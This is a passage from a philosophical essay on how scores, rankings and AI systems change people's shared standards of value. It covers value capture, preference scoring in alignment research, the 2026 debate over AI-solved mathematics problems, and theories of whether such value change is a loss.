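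Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or group with values that are rich, vague or still developing enters a setting that offers a simple, explicit version of one of those values, usually a number. They then let that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Someone who counts steps for a few months and drops the target if they feel no better has not been captured, because they still judge the number by what they wanted from it.

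People whose values have been captured may still describe them in the old words. An academic can sincerely claim to care about truth but judge every article by its citations, so a survey of academics' values would not detect the change. In an interview that Daily Nous quotes in *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls becoming obsessed with journal and department rankings, and writing philosophy that was boring to write.

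Numbers have an advantage even when people think alone. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe what they can process easily, even if the only difference is a more legible typeface, and Nguyen suggests that the same tendency favors numbers. Clear targets are also pleasant. Games are enjoyable partly because players know exactly what their goal is and how well they are doing, and a step count gives people some of that clarity in ordinary life.

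The advantage grows when people have to justify themselves to others. Explaining why a sad old waltz is good takes some shared experience, but anyone can see that 900 plays is more than 400. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only locals could tell how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres without knowing how good the soil is, which is what a family most needs to know.

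Nguyen objects that people who adopt such values end up with goals that fit them less well. The objection isn't that the values come from outside, since most values do, or that people never agreed to them, since many buy step counters because they want the motivation. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen argues that people find out which goals suit them by living with them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to move up the standard difficulty scale brought mostly dread, but aiming for graceful climbs made the sport a pleasure. Groups learn this way too. Improvising comedians learned over many performances that it helps to accept every suggestion and build on it, though the same rule would work badly in most philosophy seminars.

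People who adopt a ready-made score stop making such adjustments, partly because they have to. Users can't change how a Fitbit counts, and if everyone adjusted a score, it would no longer allow comparisons. Even a group that designs its own score has this problem to some extent. In an example Nguyen based on experience, humanities departments set themselves targets for more posts and a more diverse faculty. They also wanted more creative colleagues, but they left creativity out because they couldn't track it from year to year.

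### The law school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants read about them, visited them and talked to people. Some schools trained scholars, some trained corporate lawyers, and others tried to help neglected local communities. Choosing between them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

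Once the magazine published its list, most applicants relied on it. The formula depended mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that focused on other things fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their distinctive missions. This narrowed the standard rather than replacing it, because able students and good jobs had presumably always been part of it.

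The schools may not have been captured. Administrators, like the students who stayed on TikTok, could keep their old preferences and still feel unable to act on them. The applicants are better evidence of capture. In online discussions, most seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake and assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. But people who discuss admissions online may be unusually interested in rank. Employers also look at the rankings, so applicants who only wanted a good job would have behaved in much the same way.

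Another of Nguyen's examples partly avoids this difficulty. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index warned that it was a gross oversimplification. No money depended on it, though prestige is a kind of reward. Governments all over the world still became preoccupied with their positions, according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry.

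### What people stop noticing

People whose values have been captured by a score might still discover their mistake, but what Nguyen calls value collapse makes this less likely. People notice what they value, and an explicit score defines that sharply, so they dismiss everything else before finding out whether it matters. A teacher who judges pupils by their average grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then lack the experience that would show her what the grades leave out.

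AI could make it even harder to notice what a score leaves out. Suppose a company receives 500 job applications. Someone who reads them looking for good grades may be struck by an applicant who spent four years running a dance hall, and realise that the company needs people who can calm a crowd. If a program passes on only the twenty applications that best match the company's criteria, nobody sees that one. As the program gets better at applying the criteria, the company learns less about whether they are the right ones. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on its user's known interests could similarly keep that person from discovering new ones.

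A quick remedy is to have people read thirty of the rejected applications, picked at random. Scoring should also be compared with how people actually read applications, since a tired manager may skip the unusual ones too.

### How AI developers score answers

AI developers turn "better" into a score at several stages. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, have one language model judge another's work, and compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One common method for the first stage, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a number r such that

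chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, about 73% of raters should prefer A. If the scores are equal, the raters should split evenly. But raters might split evenly because half find A clearly better and the other half B, because they all find the choice hard, or because they are all guessing. The scores are equal in all three cases, even though the first suggests that the raters share no standard and the second is compatible with a strong shared one.

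*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers mean by the "human values" they want AI to follow. The review covers 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024, and two people assessed each one.

| Finding | Share of papers | How often the readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
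| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Didn't specify whose values they meant | 91% | 80% |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last figure is unreliable because the readers agreed only about half the time. The figure for preferences is more reliable for these papers, but it may exaggerate how common the practice is in the whole field. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential studies, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles.

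Researchers who never define "better" end up using the definition implied by their raters' choices. Smart and colleagues also found researchers replacing raters with language models, on the grounds that people are slow, expensive or unreliable. Many of the papers reused Anthropic's criteria that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. When a model simply applies these criteria, developers lose a chance to improve them, because a human rater might have complained that they leave something out.

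None of this is value capture if developers treat their scores as rough guides. One sign that they do would be replacing a benchmark because they decided it rewards the wrong things, rather than because models now get nearly full marks.

### Options that no score can rank

In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that AI developers misunderstand how values compare. They assume that if two options are comparable at all, the first must be better than, worse than or equal to the second. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility.

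Suppose a company has two applicants for a job. Arun is very productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and a fine colleague. The hiring committee thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement would decide the matter, and Arun with one extra certificate would be better than Bing. The committee may reject that as well. But no score can represent this set of judgments. If s is the score and neither applicant is better, then s(Arun) = s(Bing), and so

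s(Arun with the certificate) > s(Arun) = s(Bing)

Chang calls such options "on a par." They are very different and each is better in some respects, but they are in the same range overall, as two essays can be when both deserve a B.

A critic could reply that the committee is merely uncertain. Chang answers with a choice between two teas. Someone who has just tasted both has nothing more to learn about which they enjoy more, but may still find that neither is better and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. A critic could also reply that "the best applicant" is vague. Chang answers that people can settle vague cases arbitrarily, but nobody should toss a coin over whether to put a child in foster care. This answer is less convincing, because a coin toss might be wrong for other reasons, such as the respect owed to the family.

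Chang argues that Arun and Bing can still be compared, so the ranking has no gap of the kind found in a loss of comparison. Her reason is that people can choose rationally between very different careers, which would be impossible if the careers were not comparable. If she is right, failing to rank two songs doesn't always mean that a town's standard has broken down, because people who share a standard may agree that the songs are on a par.

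Chang wants hiring programs to identify such cases and return them to people. If the committee then commits the company to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun first, and uses the new weight from then on. Chang insists that people have to make the commitment themselves, because committing to something can give them reasons they didn't have before. The proposal could be useful even if Chang is wrong about this, since a group often works out what it cares about by arguing over hard cases. But the program will also use the new weight to choose between later applicants whom the committee never discusses. A single decision could therefore fix the company's standard unless somebody regularly checks how many results depend on it.

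The problem is less serious for chatbots, which can explain that two careers are both good and leave the choice to the user. Whether they do depends partly on whether raters reward such answers.

### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

On 11 September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow (Joseph Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). By 21 September, the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

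The medallists argued that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark, although solving them is only a proxy for understanding. The proxy used to work because a solution reliably indicated new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills. An AI system can provide the answer without any of this. The medallists feared that a flood of such answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, and complained that rushed announcements left no time to credit earlier work.

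More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but other mathematicians had objections. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to understand. But he objected to putting understanding first. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell either group that they had the wrong temperament. On this account, mathematicians never agreed on which aim mattered more, and hardly needed to while the same achievement served both.

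In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters more than results but objects that universities already judge mathematicians by counting papers and citations. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that, under the economics of the field, results were mistaken for the work itself long before AI models existed. If so, AI has revealed value capture that was already under way.

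In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of understanding and even proof have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude, once a great scientific challenge and now something GPS does for everyone. The comparison is fair if people mainly wanted the answer, as sailors did, but less fair if they wanted the insight that came from looking for it. The economist Joshua Gans offers a closer comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He recalls library shelves where people looking for one book would find a more interesting one nearby. Online search gives them the book they wanted without that chance discovery.

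OpenAI has changed how it publishes its results. It consulted an independent advisory group, and in October it promised better citations and explanations in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and announced that it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI has thus accepted the medallists' distinction between results and understanding, but it leaves much of the work of understanding to mathematicians. They are more likely to do that work if universities hire people who explain machine proofs. If hiring committees count solved problems instead, even mathematicians who signed the declaration may end up working to increase their count.

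### What scores are good for

People without connections have good reason to want scores. Before the law school rankings, an applicant from a family of lawyers could ask relatives which schools were good, while other applicants had to rely more on what the schools told them. An interviewer who judges "promise" may favour people who seem familiar, as Bourdieu thought teachers did, and such favouritism is hard to prove. The hide had the same weakness, because it depended on an official's judgement of how much land a family needed, and the official could be generous to a cousin. Acres are harder to manipulate because anyone with a measuring chain can check them.

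Scores can also hide favouritism. Chang describes an Amazon recruitment program that looked for applicants who resembled the company's past hires. Most of those were men, so it marked down applications that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. Another program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients tended to get less care than equally ill white patients, so the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have chosen. But because its predictions were numbers, researchers could compare them with how ill the patients were and expose the bias. The same bias would have been much harder to show in thousands of doctors' private impressions.

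Nguyen accepts that strangers need precise common targets for some purposes, such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population. He proposes "value federalism", in which very large groups share some values and leave others to small communities or individuals, much as countries leave some laws to their cities. Standards for good music, for example, can be left to smaller groups because the world gains little from a single measure.

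Publishers can also let readers decide how much each score matters. Suppose one law school scores 90 for its students' test results, 80 for graduates' jobs and 40 for free legal help to its neighbours, while another scores 70, 85 and 95. A magazine that ranks schools by the average of the first two scores would put the first school ahead by 85 to 77.5. An applicant who cares equally about all three would put the second ahead by 83.3 to 70. If the magazine published the three scores without a total, it would still expose a school whose graduates can't find work, but applicants would have to do their own weighing. This wouldn't help with qualities nobody has measured, though, and somebody else would probably add up the scores and publish the total.

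### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want to record values in a form that is richer than preferences or written principles and that both AI systems and institutions can use. They think preferences are inadequate because a ranking treats an addiction, a fad and a principle alike, and leaves out people's reasons. Written principles, in their view, leave too much open. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

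A thick model of value limits what can count as a value without choosing particular values, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence. It might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. It might require that a community accept a norm, that a value hold up from many points of view, or that a new value improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect, which helps explain when each should come first. Such steps resemble von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences, but each needs a reason beyond preference.

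One system uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. People on both sides of the abortion debate might want to be sure the response was kind, whereas asking which advice they prefer would mostly divide them, and asking for principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

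Thick models preserve reasons that a rating would lose, and give people something to argue about. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the models are still mostly theoretical. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value. They point out that a phrase like "family values" may only signal loyalty to a political camp, or it may be shorthand for a considered view about how to raise children. A filter that removed every slogan could also remove some considered views.

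Nguyen's argument about scale also applies to thick models. Edelman and colleagues want values to pass from users to companies, markets and regulators without distortion, but Nguyen thinks information must lose much of its context to travel that far. A regulator comparing forty companies will probably want a figure, such as the share of users who report that a service supports their values, and companies would then try to raise this new score.

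Thick models have a better chance of avoiding this if people can keep revising them based on experience. Researchers could test that by having music services in some towns use ordinary ratings and those in other towns use a thick model. After a year, they would ask listeners whether the recorded values still fitted, and check whether the services changed anything when listeners said they didn't.

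## If everyone's standards changed, would anything have been lost?

Asking listeners whether a record of their values is still accurate can show that a town's standard has changed, but not whether the change was a loss. That depends partly on what makes a song good.

Suppose that over thirty years everyone in the imaginary town comes to judge songs by their first five seconds. The music service never deceived anyone, the bands earn as much as before, and people enjoy the new songs as much as their grandparents enjoyed waltzes. Nobody wants to return to the old standard, which required a good song to be danceable, inventive and worth listening to for its words. Philosophers would disagree about whether this town has lost anything.

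### If "better" doesn't depend on us

Realists about value think that some things are better than others regardless of how anyone feels about them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Most people think he is making a mistake, and that it would still be a mistake if everyone came to share his indifference. Similarly, a realist about music thinks that if the waltzes in the town were better, they still are, and people have lost the ability to tell.

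Hume located beauty in the mind rather than in things, so he was not a realist of this kind. But he noticed how readily people treat some rankings as facts. Anyone who called the poet John Ogilby Milton's equal, he wrote, would seem as absurd as someone who claimed a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He was just as sure that Joseph Addison was a far better writer than John Bunyan, but many critics now think the opposite.

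So if realism is true, there may have been a loss, but realism alone doesn't show that there was, because the grandparents may have been the ones with poor taste. Realists also have to explain how anyone finds out which songs are good. If a song's quality doesn't depend on what people feel, it is unclear why their feelings should be any guide to it. It is much easier to believe that agony is bad regardless of anyone's opinion than that waltzes are good regardless of it.

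### If "better" depends on what we would value

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, tied value to human psychology without implying that everything people like is good. He defined values as exactly the things we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, as when a smoker wants to want good health more than cigarettes, and that conditions are ideal when people can fully imagine what the thing would be like.

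The town's present opinion of waltzes therefore doesn't settle whether waltzes are good, because most residents have never danced one. If they would want to love waltzes once they knew what those Saturday nights were like, then Lewis and the realist agree that waltzes are still good and that the town no longer recognizes their value.

One test would be to give some residents a year of waltzes, with lessons and partners, and then ask whether they want to be people who love waltzes. But if preferences adapt to the status quo, as von Weizsäcker thinks, they might say yes after a year of anything. A second group would therefore have to spend the year on some other unfamiliar music. If both groups came to love the music they were given, the experiment would have shown only the effect of habit.

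The case is harder if the residents' dispositions really have changed, so that they would not value waltzes even if they were fully acquainted with them. Whether anything has been lost then depends on who "we" are. In a passage that Marques (2019) quotes in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, Lewis says that by calling something a value he means that all mankind are disposed to value it. If that is false, he means that everyone nowadays is, and if necessary he narrows the claim to himself and his listener, or to himself alone. He describes the result as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

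| Who "we" are | Verdict on the town |
|---|---|
| People before the change | Waltzes are still better, whatever the town now thinks |
| People after the change | The new songs are better, and always were |
| Whoever is alive at the time | Waltzes were better then, and the new songs are better now |
| Everyone, before and after | Neither is better, because nothing about them appeals to both groups |

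López de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, reads Lewis's "we" as the speaker and anyone with the same dispositions. On this reading "we" is flexible, meaning that it would have picked out a different group if the speaker had been disposed differently. López de Sa discusses how things might have been, but the same idea applied to changes over time gives the third row of the table. A music service could then make its songs good by changing its listeners thoroughly enough. Lewis denied that his theory had quite this consequence for people who might have been different, though he admitted that it came "too close for comfort".

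The first row avoids the problem, but a resident born after the change can use "we" for their own generation in the same way, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either speaker's use. Against the last row, Marques reports the philosopher Andy Egan's objection that if "we" means everybody, there may be no values at all, since perhaps nothing appeals to everyone.

Smith (2009) discusses a related theory in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value*, and under that theory it would not matter who "we" are. The theory ties value to what people would want if they reasoned well from full information and coherent desires, and Smith expects everyone who did so to agree. If he is right, the two generations would agree about waltzes if they reasoned this way. Such agreement may be plausible about cruelty, but it is hard to see what reasoning would bring everyone to the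 same view of a dance tune.

Lewis's theory therefore gives a firm answer only if the change was shallow. In that case the waltzes are still good for the people who ignore them. If the change was deep, the theory explains why two careful people could give opposite answers, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

### If each period is right by its own standard

Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, distinguishes two kinds of relativism. The mild kind, as in the advice to do in Rome as the Romans do, rests on a principle that isn't itself relative, such as respect for one's hosts. A mild relativist might hold that bands should always play what their neighbours can enjoy together. Waltzes could then be right for one generation and the new songs for another, and the two periods could still be compared by how well their music brought people together.

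Radical relativists go further and hold that every standard is valid only where people practise it. Each generation can still rank both periods by its own standard, but it can't show that the other generation's ranking is mistaken, because nobody can stand outside both periods to compare them. If no such neutral standpoint ever existed, the music service can't have taken it away. A radical relativist who blames AI for the lack of one would also have to blame every earlier change of standard, including the town's decision to take women seriously as bandleaders.

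Radical relativism also risks contradicting itself. If the claim that all standards are relative is true everywhere, then at least one claim about value isn't relative. If it is true only in some societies, people in other societies can ignore it. Raz accepts that relativists can avoid the contradiction by making truth relative to a perspective, but then many people who think they disagree don't actually disagree. He would revise the concept of truth in this way only as a last resort.

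Even a relativist can find a loss in the town if its shared standard fragments. Marques points out that talking about value not only states opinions but also helps people build relationships by discovering what they have in common. If each household judged music by its own standard and stopped arguing with the others, every household might be right in its own terms and still miss the arguments.

### If standards need practices

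Raz's view lies between realism and relativism. He argues that some values exist only if people have at some time kept up a practice that sustains them. His main example is opera. Nobody could be good at singing opera until operas existed. He also doubts that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered an excellence that already existed.

A practice is necessary for such values but not sufficient, so a town can't make something good just by doing it often. People still have to argue about whether what they practise is any good. Some values don't need a practice at all. Raz exempts the beauty of sunsets, simple pleasures of the senses, the worth of people, and conditions such as freedom and not being treated unjustly, so cheating the drummer would be unfair whatever the town's habits were.

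Raz thinks a value can outlive the practice that created it. The Greeks' theatrical practices ended long ago, but the excellence of Greek tragedy remains. On this view, the merits of a good waltz would survive after the last waltz band was gone, but the town would lose contact with them. Raz treats the value of an unread novel as unfulfilled, and the value of a waltz that nobody dances to would be wasted in the same way.

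How bad the loss is depends on how easily people could recover what was lost. Raz says that people can rediscover a forgotten value from records alone. But he also thinks that much of what people understand about values is implicit, and that they pass it on through personal contact. In his example, John knows the bus timetable perfectly and could write down everything he knows about the buses, while Jane, a good judge of wine, weighs so many things against one another that she could never fully explain her choices. The town could keep every recording and every review and still lose the people who have judgment like Jane's. A chatbot that had read all the reviews might help people start again, but it would have learned mainly from what critics managed to write down.

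Raz is more relaxed about the new songs. He argues that people usually judge a thing as a member of some kind, such as a good apple or a good party. One church can be an outstanding Byzantine church and another a very good Gothic one, though the features that make the first good would spoil the second. There may be no way to rank the two. Similarly, a song with a brilliant opening may be excellent of its kind without making the waltzes any worse. It would be a mistake to judge a waltz by the standards for that kind of song. A service does roughly this when it scores all music by how soon people skip it.

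Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) makes the related argument that people can value something in a particular way only where others uphold norms for doing so. Loving a friend, respecting a stranger, admiring a painting and using a tool are different ways of valuing, and they differ in kind as well as strength. A resident could still enjoy a waltz alone through headphones, but could honour a singer by falling silent for the last verse only if the others in the room knew what the silence meant.

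In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) offers the strongest grounds for thinking that the town has lost something. He imagines teaching chess to a child who plays only to win candy. The candy is an external good, which the child could get in many other ways. People can get the goods internal to chess, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, only by playing. A child who cheats may still win candy but gains none of the internal goods. *Missing the point?* (2026) describes another of MacIntyre's examples, portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

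For the town's bands, money and play counts are external goods. If they write whatever stops people scrolling, they may earn as much as their grandparents did but never experience what it is like to hold a dance floor together for ten minutes. MacIntyre thought that practices need institutions but that institutions tend to corrupt them. According to ProPEL Matters' *macintyre on practices and education* (2015), practices could not resist that corruption without justice, courage and truthfulness. But if the bands criticise one another's openings, discover new techniques and would be ashamed to steal one, they have a new practice with internal goods of its own.

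### What if the service trains the judges?

MacIntyre also held that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. Residents who have never danced a waltz are therefore poorly qualified to say that nothing has been lost, and their grandparents are no better qualified to dismiss the new songs.

Hume took the joint verdict of qualified judges as the standard. These judges have good sense and a delicate taste, and they have practised on one kind of art, compared many examples and cleared their minds of prejudice. He thought that such people were rare, and that the rest of us go wrong in predictable ways. Someone who has never compared different kinds of beauty will admire even the crudest painting for its bright colours and some likeness to its subject. Hume also described a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon grows dull, which is the kind that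 judging a song by its first five seconds would reward.

Suppose, though, that the town's critics have learned everything they know about music from the service. They have had plenty of practice, but only with songs it selected, so their comparisons are narrow and they have no way of noticing. They will probably agree with one another, but their agreement is little more evidence of a song's quality than one critic's opinion would be, because they all learned from the same source.

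The same problem affects Hume's other test, time. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London. Hume trusted this record because a poet's friends, enemies and fashions don't last that long or travel that far. The test would be much weaker if one service reached all four cities and determined which old poems stayed in circulation.

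An intermediary could also produce better judges than any Hume knew. He observed that many people, left to themselves, have only a faint sense of beauty but enjoy a fine stroke when someone points it out, and that each convert wins over others. A chatbot can point things out at any hour, and a music service can offer more comparisons in a week than an eighteenth-century critic could find in a year. The result depends largely on whether the service uses that power to widen people's experience, and on whether some critics still learn elsewhere.

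Hume insisted that whether someone is a good judge is a question of fact, so a sceptical town could check. It could make a small change to a recording and see which critics notice, as the wine tasters noticed the key. It could then compare the verdicts of critics who learned from the service with those of equally sharp critics who didn't. If the two groups agreed the new songs were better, that would be good evidence that the town had improved. If they split by age or temperament, the difference might be blameless. Hume thought a reader might reasonably prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could settle which preference was right.

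### Narrowing, fragmentation and freezing

The town's change was a replacement. The theories also disagree about the other four forms of erosion.

| | Realist | Lewis | Radical relativist | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | People miss merits that are still there | A loss if people would still want to care about the neglected merits | The neglected merits no longer count | The neglected merits survive, but go to waste |
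| Fragmentation | Households that are wrong have nobody to correct them | Households may mean different things by "good" | Each household is right by its own standard | Old values survive, but new ones struggle to form |
| Freezing | Harmful if the standard is mistaken | Harmful if people's dispositions have moved on | There is no mistake to correct | New kinds of excellence can't develop |
| Loss of comparison | One period may be better, but nobody can tell | Depends on who "we" are | Follows from any complete change of standard | Common between different kinds, even without a change |

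Raz's entries for fragmentation and freezing follow from how he thinks new values arise. Artistic and social revolutionaries often persuade people to abandon old values, but their visions rarely come true as intended. New forms of the good need time and many repeated interactions before they are definite enough to pursue. A town that gave up waltzes for a shared passion for five-second openings might form a new good this way, but if each listener got a private stream of songs that changed every month, the town might give up the old good without ever forming a new one.

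Loss of comparison looks less alarming in the last column than it sounds. Lewis would have agreed with Raz here, because he believed, in a passage Nolan quotes, that values conflict in ways even God could not fully reconcile. If waltzes and five-second songs were never comparable, townspeople who can't rank them understand their situation correctly. Something is lost only if people could once make a comparison and no longer can.

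### Did "better" ever have a stable meaning?

A sceptic might reply that all this assumes a standard that never existed. MacIntyre provides some of the evidence. Translators often render Homer's word *arete* as "virtue", but it also covered physical strength. "Excellence" sounds more natural, though MacIntyre argues that this translation only moves the difference between Homer and us somewhere else. Hume noticed that everyone praises prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses tells lies for no reason, while in François Fénelon's version of the story Ulysses's son would rather risk his life than depart from the truth. If words of praise have always shifted like this, the sceptic would say, the town had no stable standard to lose.

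The sceptic is right that there was no original, unchanging standard for an algorithm to destroy. Raz agrees that the standards for novels changed even between the early and middle Victorian periods. Standards often change because they leave some questions open. People interpret a standard in different ways, none of them wrong, until one interpretation catches on and becomes the new standard.

But Raz points out that such disagreements have limits. Two readers may argue about how much imagination matters in a novel compared with other merits, while both assume that imagination counts. Without some such agreement, they would have nothing to argue about. A standard can change constantly and still give people this much in common at any given time, much as a language can change over centuries while neighbours still understand each other.

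A town can lose that common ground, and the loss would be detectable. Suppose residents read their neighbours' reasons for liking a song and marked the ones they thought counted for something, even when they disagreed with the conclusion. If they used to accept most of those reasons and now accept hardly any, the sceptic's point about Homer would not address that loss.

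## Which ways of changing people's values are acceptable?

A town whose residents no longer accept one another's reasons has lost something, but some of those reasons may have been bad. People in the imaginary town once agreed that a woman couldn't lead a band, and the town was better off when they stopped believing this. Technology has helped overturn many standards that excluded people. Anyone who objects to AI's influence on values therefore has to explain why some changes are acceptable and others aren't.

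### How the pill changed a standard

Philosophers who study technology and morality often use the contraceptive pill as an example. According to van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022), most Dutch people still upheld a conservative sexual morality in public when the pill arrived in the Netherlands around 1963, but that morality changed radically over the following decades. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, whom van de Poel quotes, called the pill "a motor of moral change" but warned against overstating its effect, because many people kept their traditional views and others might have given them up without the pill.

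Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, but Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because they thought unreliable ones would lead to more abortions. The pill was so reliable that prescribing it seemed likely to prevent abortions. It was also less taboo, because taking it wasn't directly connected with having sex and some women took it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it.

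Many people's private views had become more liberal before the pill arrived. The pill made it easier to act on those views, and as more people did, the public standard weakened. But the abortion rate hardly changed. People came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, so they became less willing to accept an accidental one.

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs. It can add options, make a decision easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect within relationships, shift power between people, and change how they perceive a situation. The contraceptive pill added an option and made it easier to ignore the old sexual morality. Mobile phones changed expectations, since people who don't answer when they are out may now have to explain themselves. Chatbots could likewise change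 what employers expect of a job application.

The contraceptive pill affected people differently. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) describe the uncertainty that followed its approval in the United States in 1960. Students and staff at a Californian university wondered whether the campus health service should provide it. Many Catholics grew more accepting of contraception, while Church authorities mostly remained opposed. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of coercion in clinics and white control over Black sexuality under slavery. But they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

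In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) distinguishes three patterns. In simple change, most people in a society give up one set of values for another. In differential change, groups change in different ways, as Nickel thinks many Black Americans and evangelicals did during the sexual revolution. In emergent change, people acquire values for an activity so new that they have no old values to give up. Teenagers on the early internet, for example, came to care about open access without rejecting their earlier beliefs. Simple change replaces a shared standard and differential change can split one, but emergent change may not erode anything.

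This history shows that technology can change values, but not that the changes are usually good. Van de Poel points out that explaining a change doesn't justify it, and he doesn't judge whether the sexual revolution was good. People who call it progress may be judging by standards the pill helped establish. Their case is stronger where they can appeal to something people on both sides already cared about, such as preventing abortions, which the doctors wanted to do.

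### Is AI like the printing press?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. A price summarises information from many buyers and sellers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application similarly draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

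Earlier technologies raised similar fears. The sociologist Max Weber worried that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues think that large AI models could have either effect. The models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, which favours uniformity, but developers could also set up debates between models with different perspectives.

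The comparison with earlier technologies is a poor argument for leaving AI alone. If those technologies improved life on balance, they did so partly because people worked to control them. Editors, peer review and libel laws limited the harm from print, and deposit insurance limited the harm from banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions took sustained effort by people inside and outside the industries.

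Part of the argument is also out of date. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and reorganised information that people had produced. Since then, AI has solved major mathematical problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve, as the Fields medallists accepted in their declaration.

The influence of AI systems on shared standards can also be harder to notice and discuss than that of print or the pill. Every reader of a printed book gets the same text, so readers can discuss it and critics can review it. A chatbot adapts its answers to each user, and usually nobody else sees them. Women knew when they were taking the pill, and the public arguments about it gave people a chance to examine what was changing. But Nickel suggests that people whose social media feeds make their values more extreme may not notice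 at first.

### Can people steer the change?

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, proposes judging a change of values by how it came about. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up loving jazz, but most people would object only to how Elsa came to love it.

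Ammann thinks the difference is how much each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. A change that meets this test is legitimate, whether or not the new value is good. The test also applies to systems that prevent change, so an assistant that kept pulling Daniel back towards his old tastes would interfere with a legitimate change.

The test works poorly for good changes that people don't direct. Nickel describes how the philosopher N. J. Pleasants absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes while growing up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, and later lost them but could not remember when. It would be strange to call that change illegitimate. The test is more plausible if it requires only that people could have noticed and resisted a change, not that they directed it.

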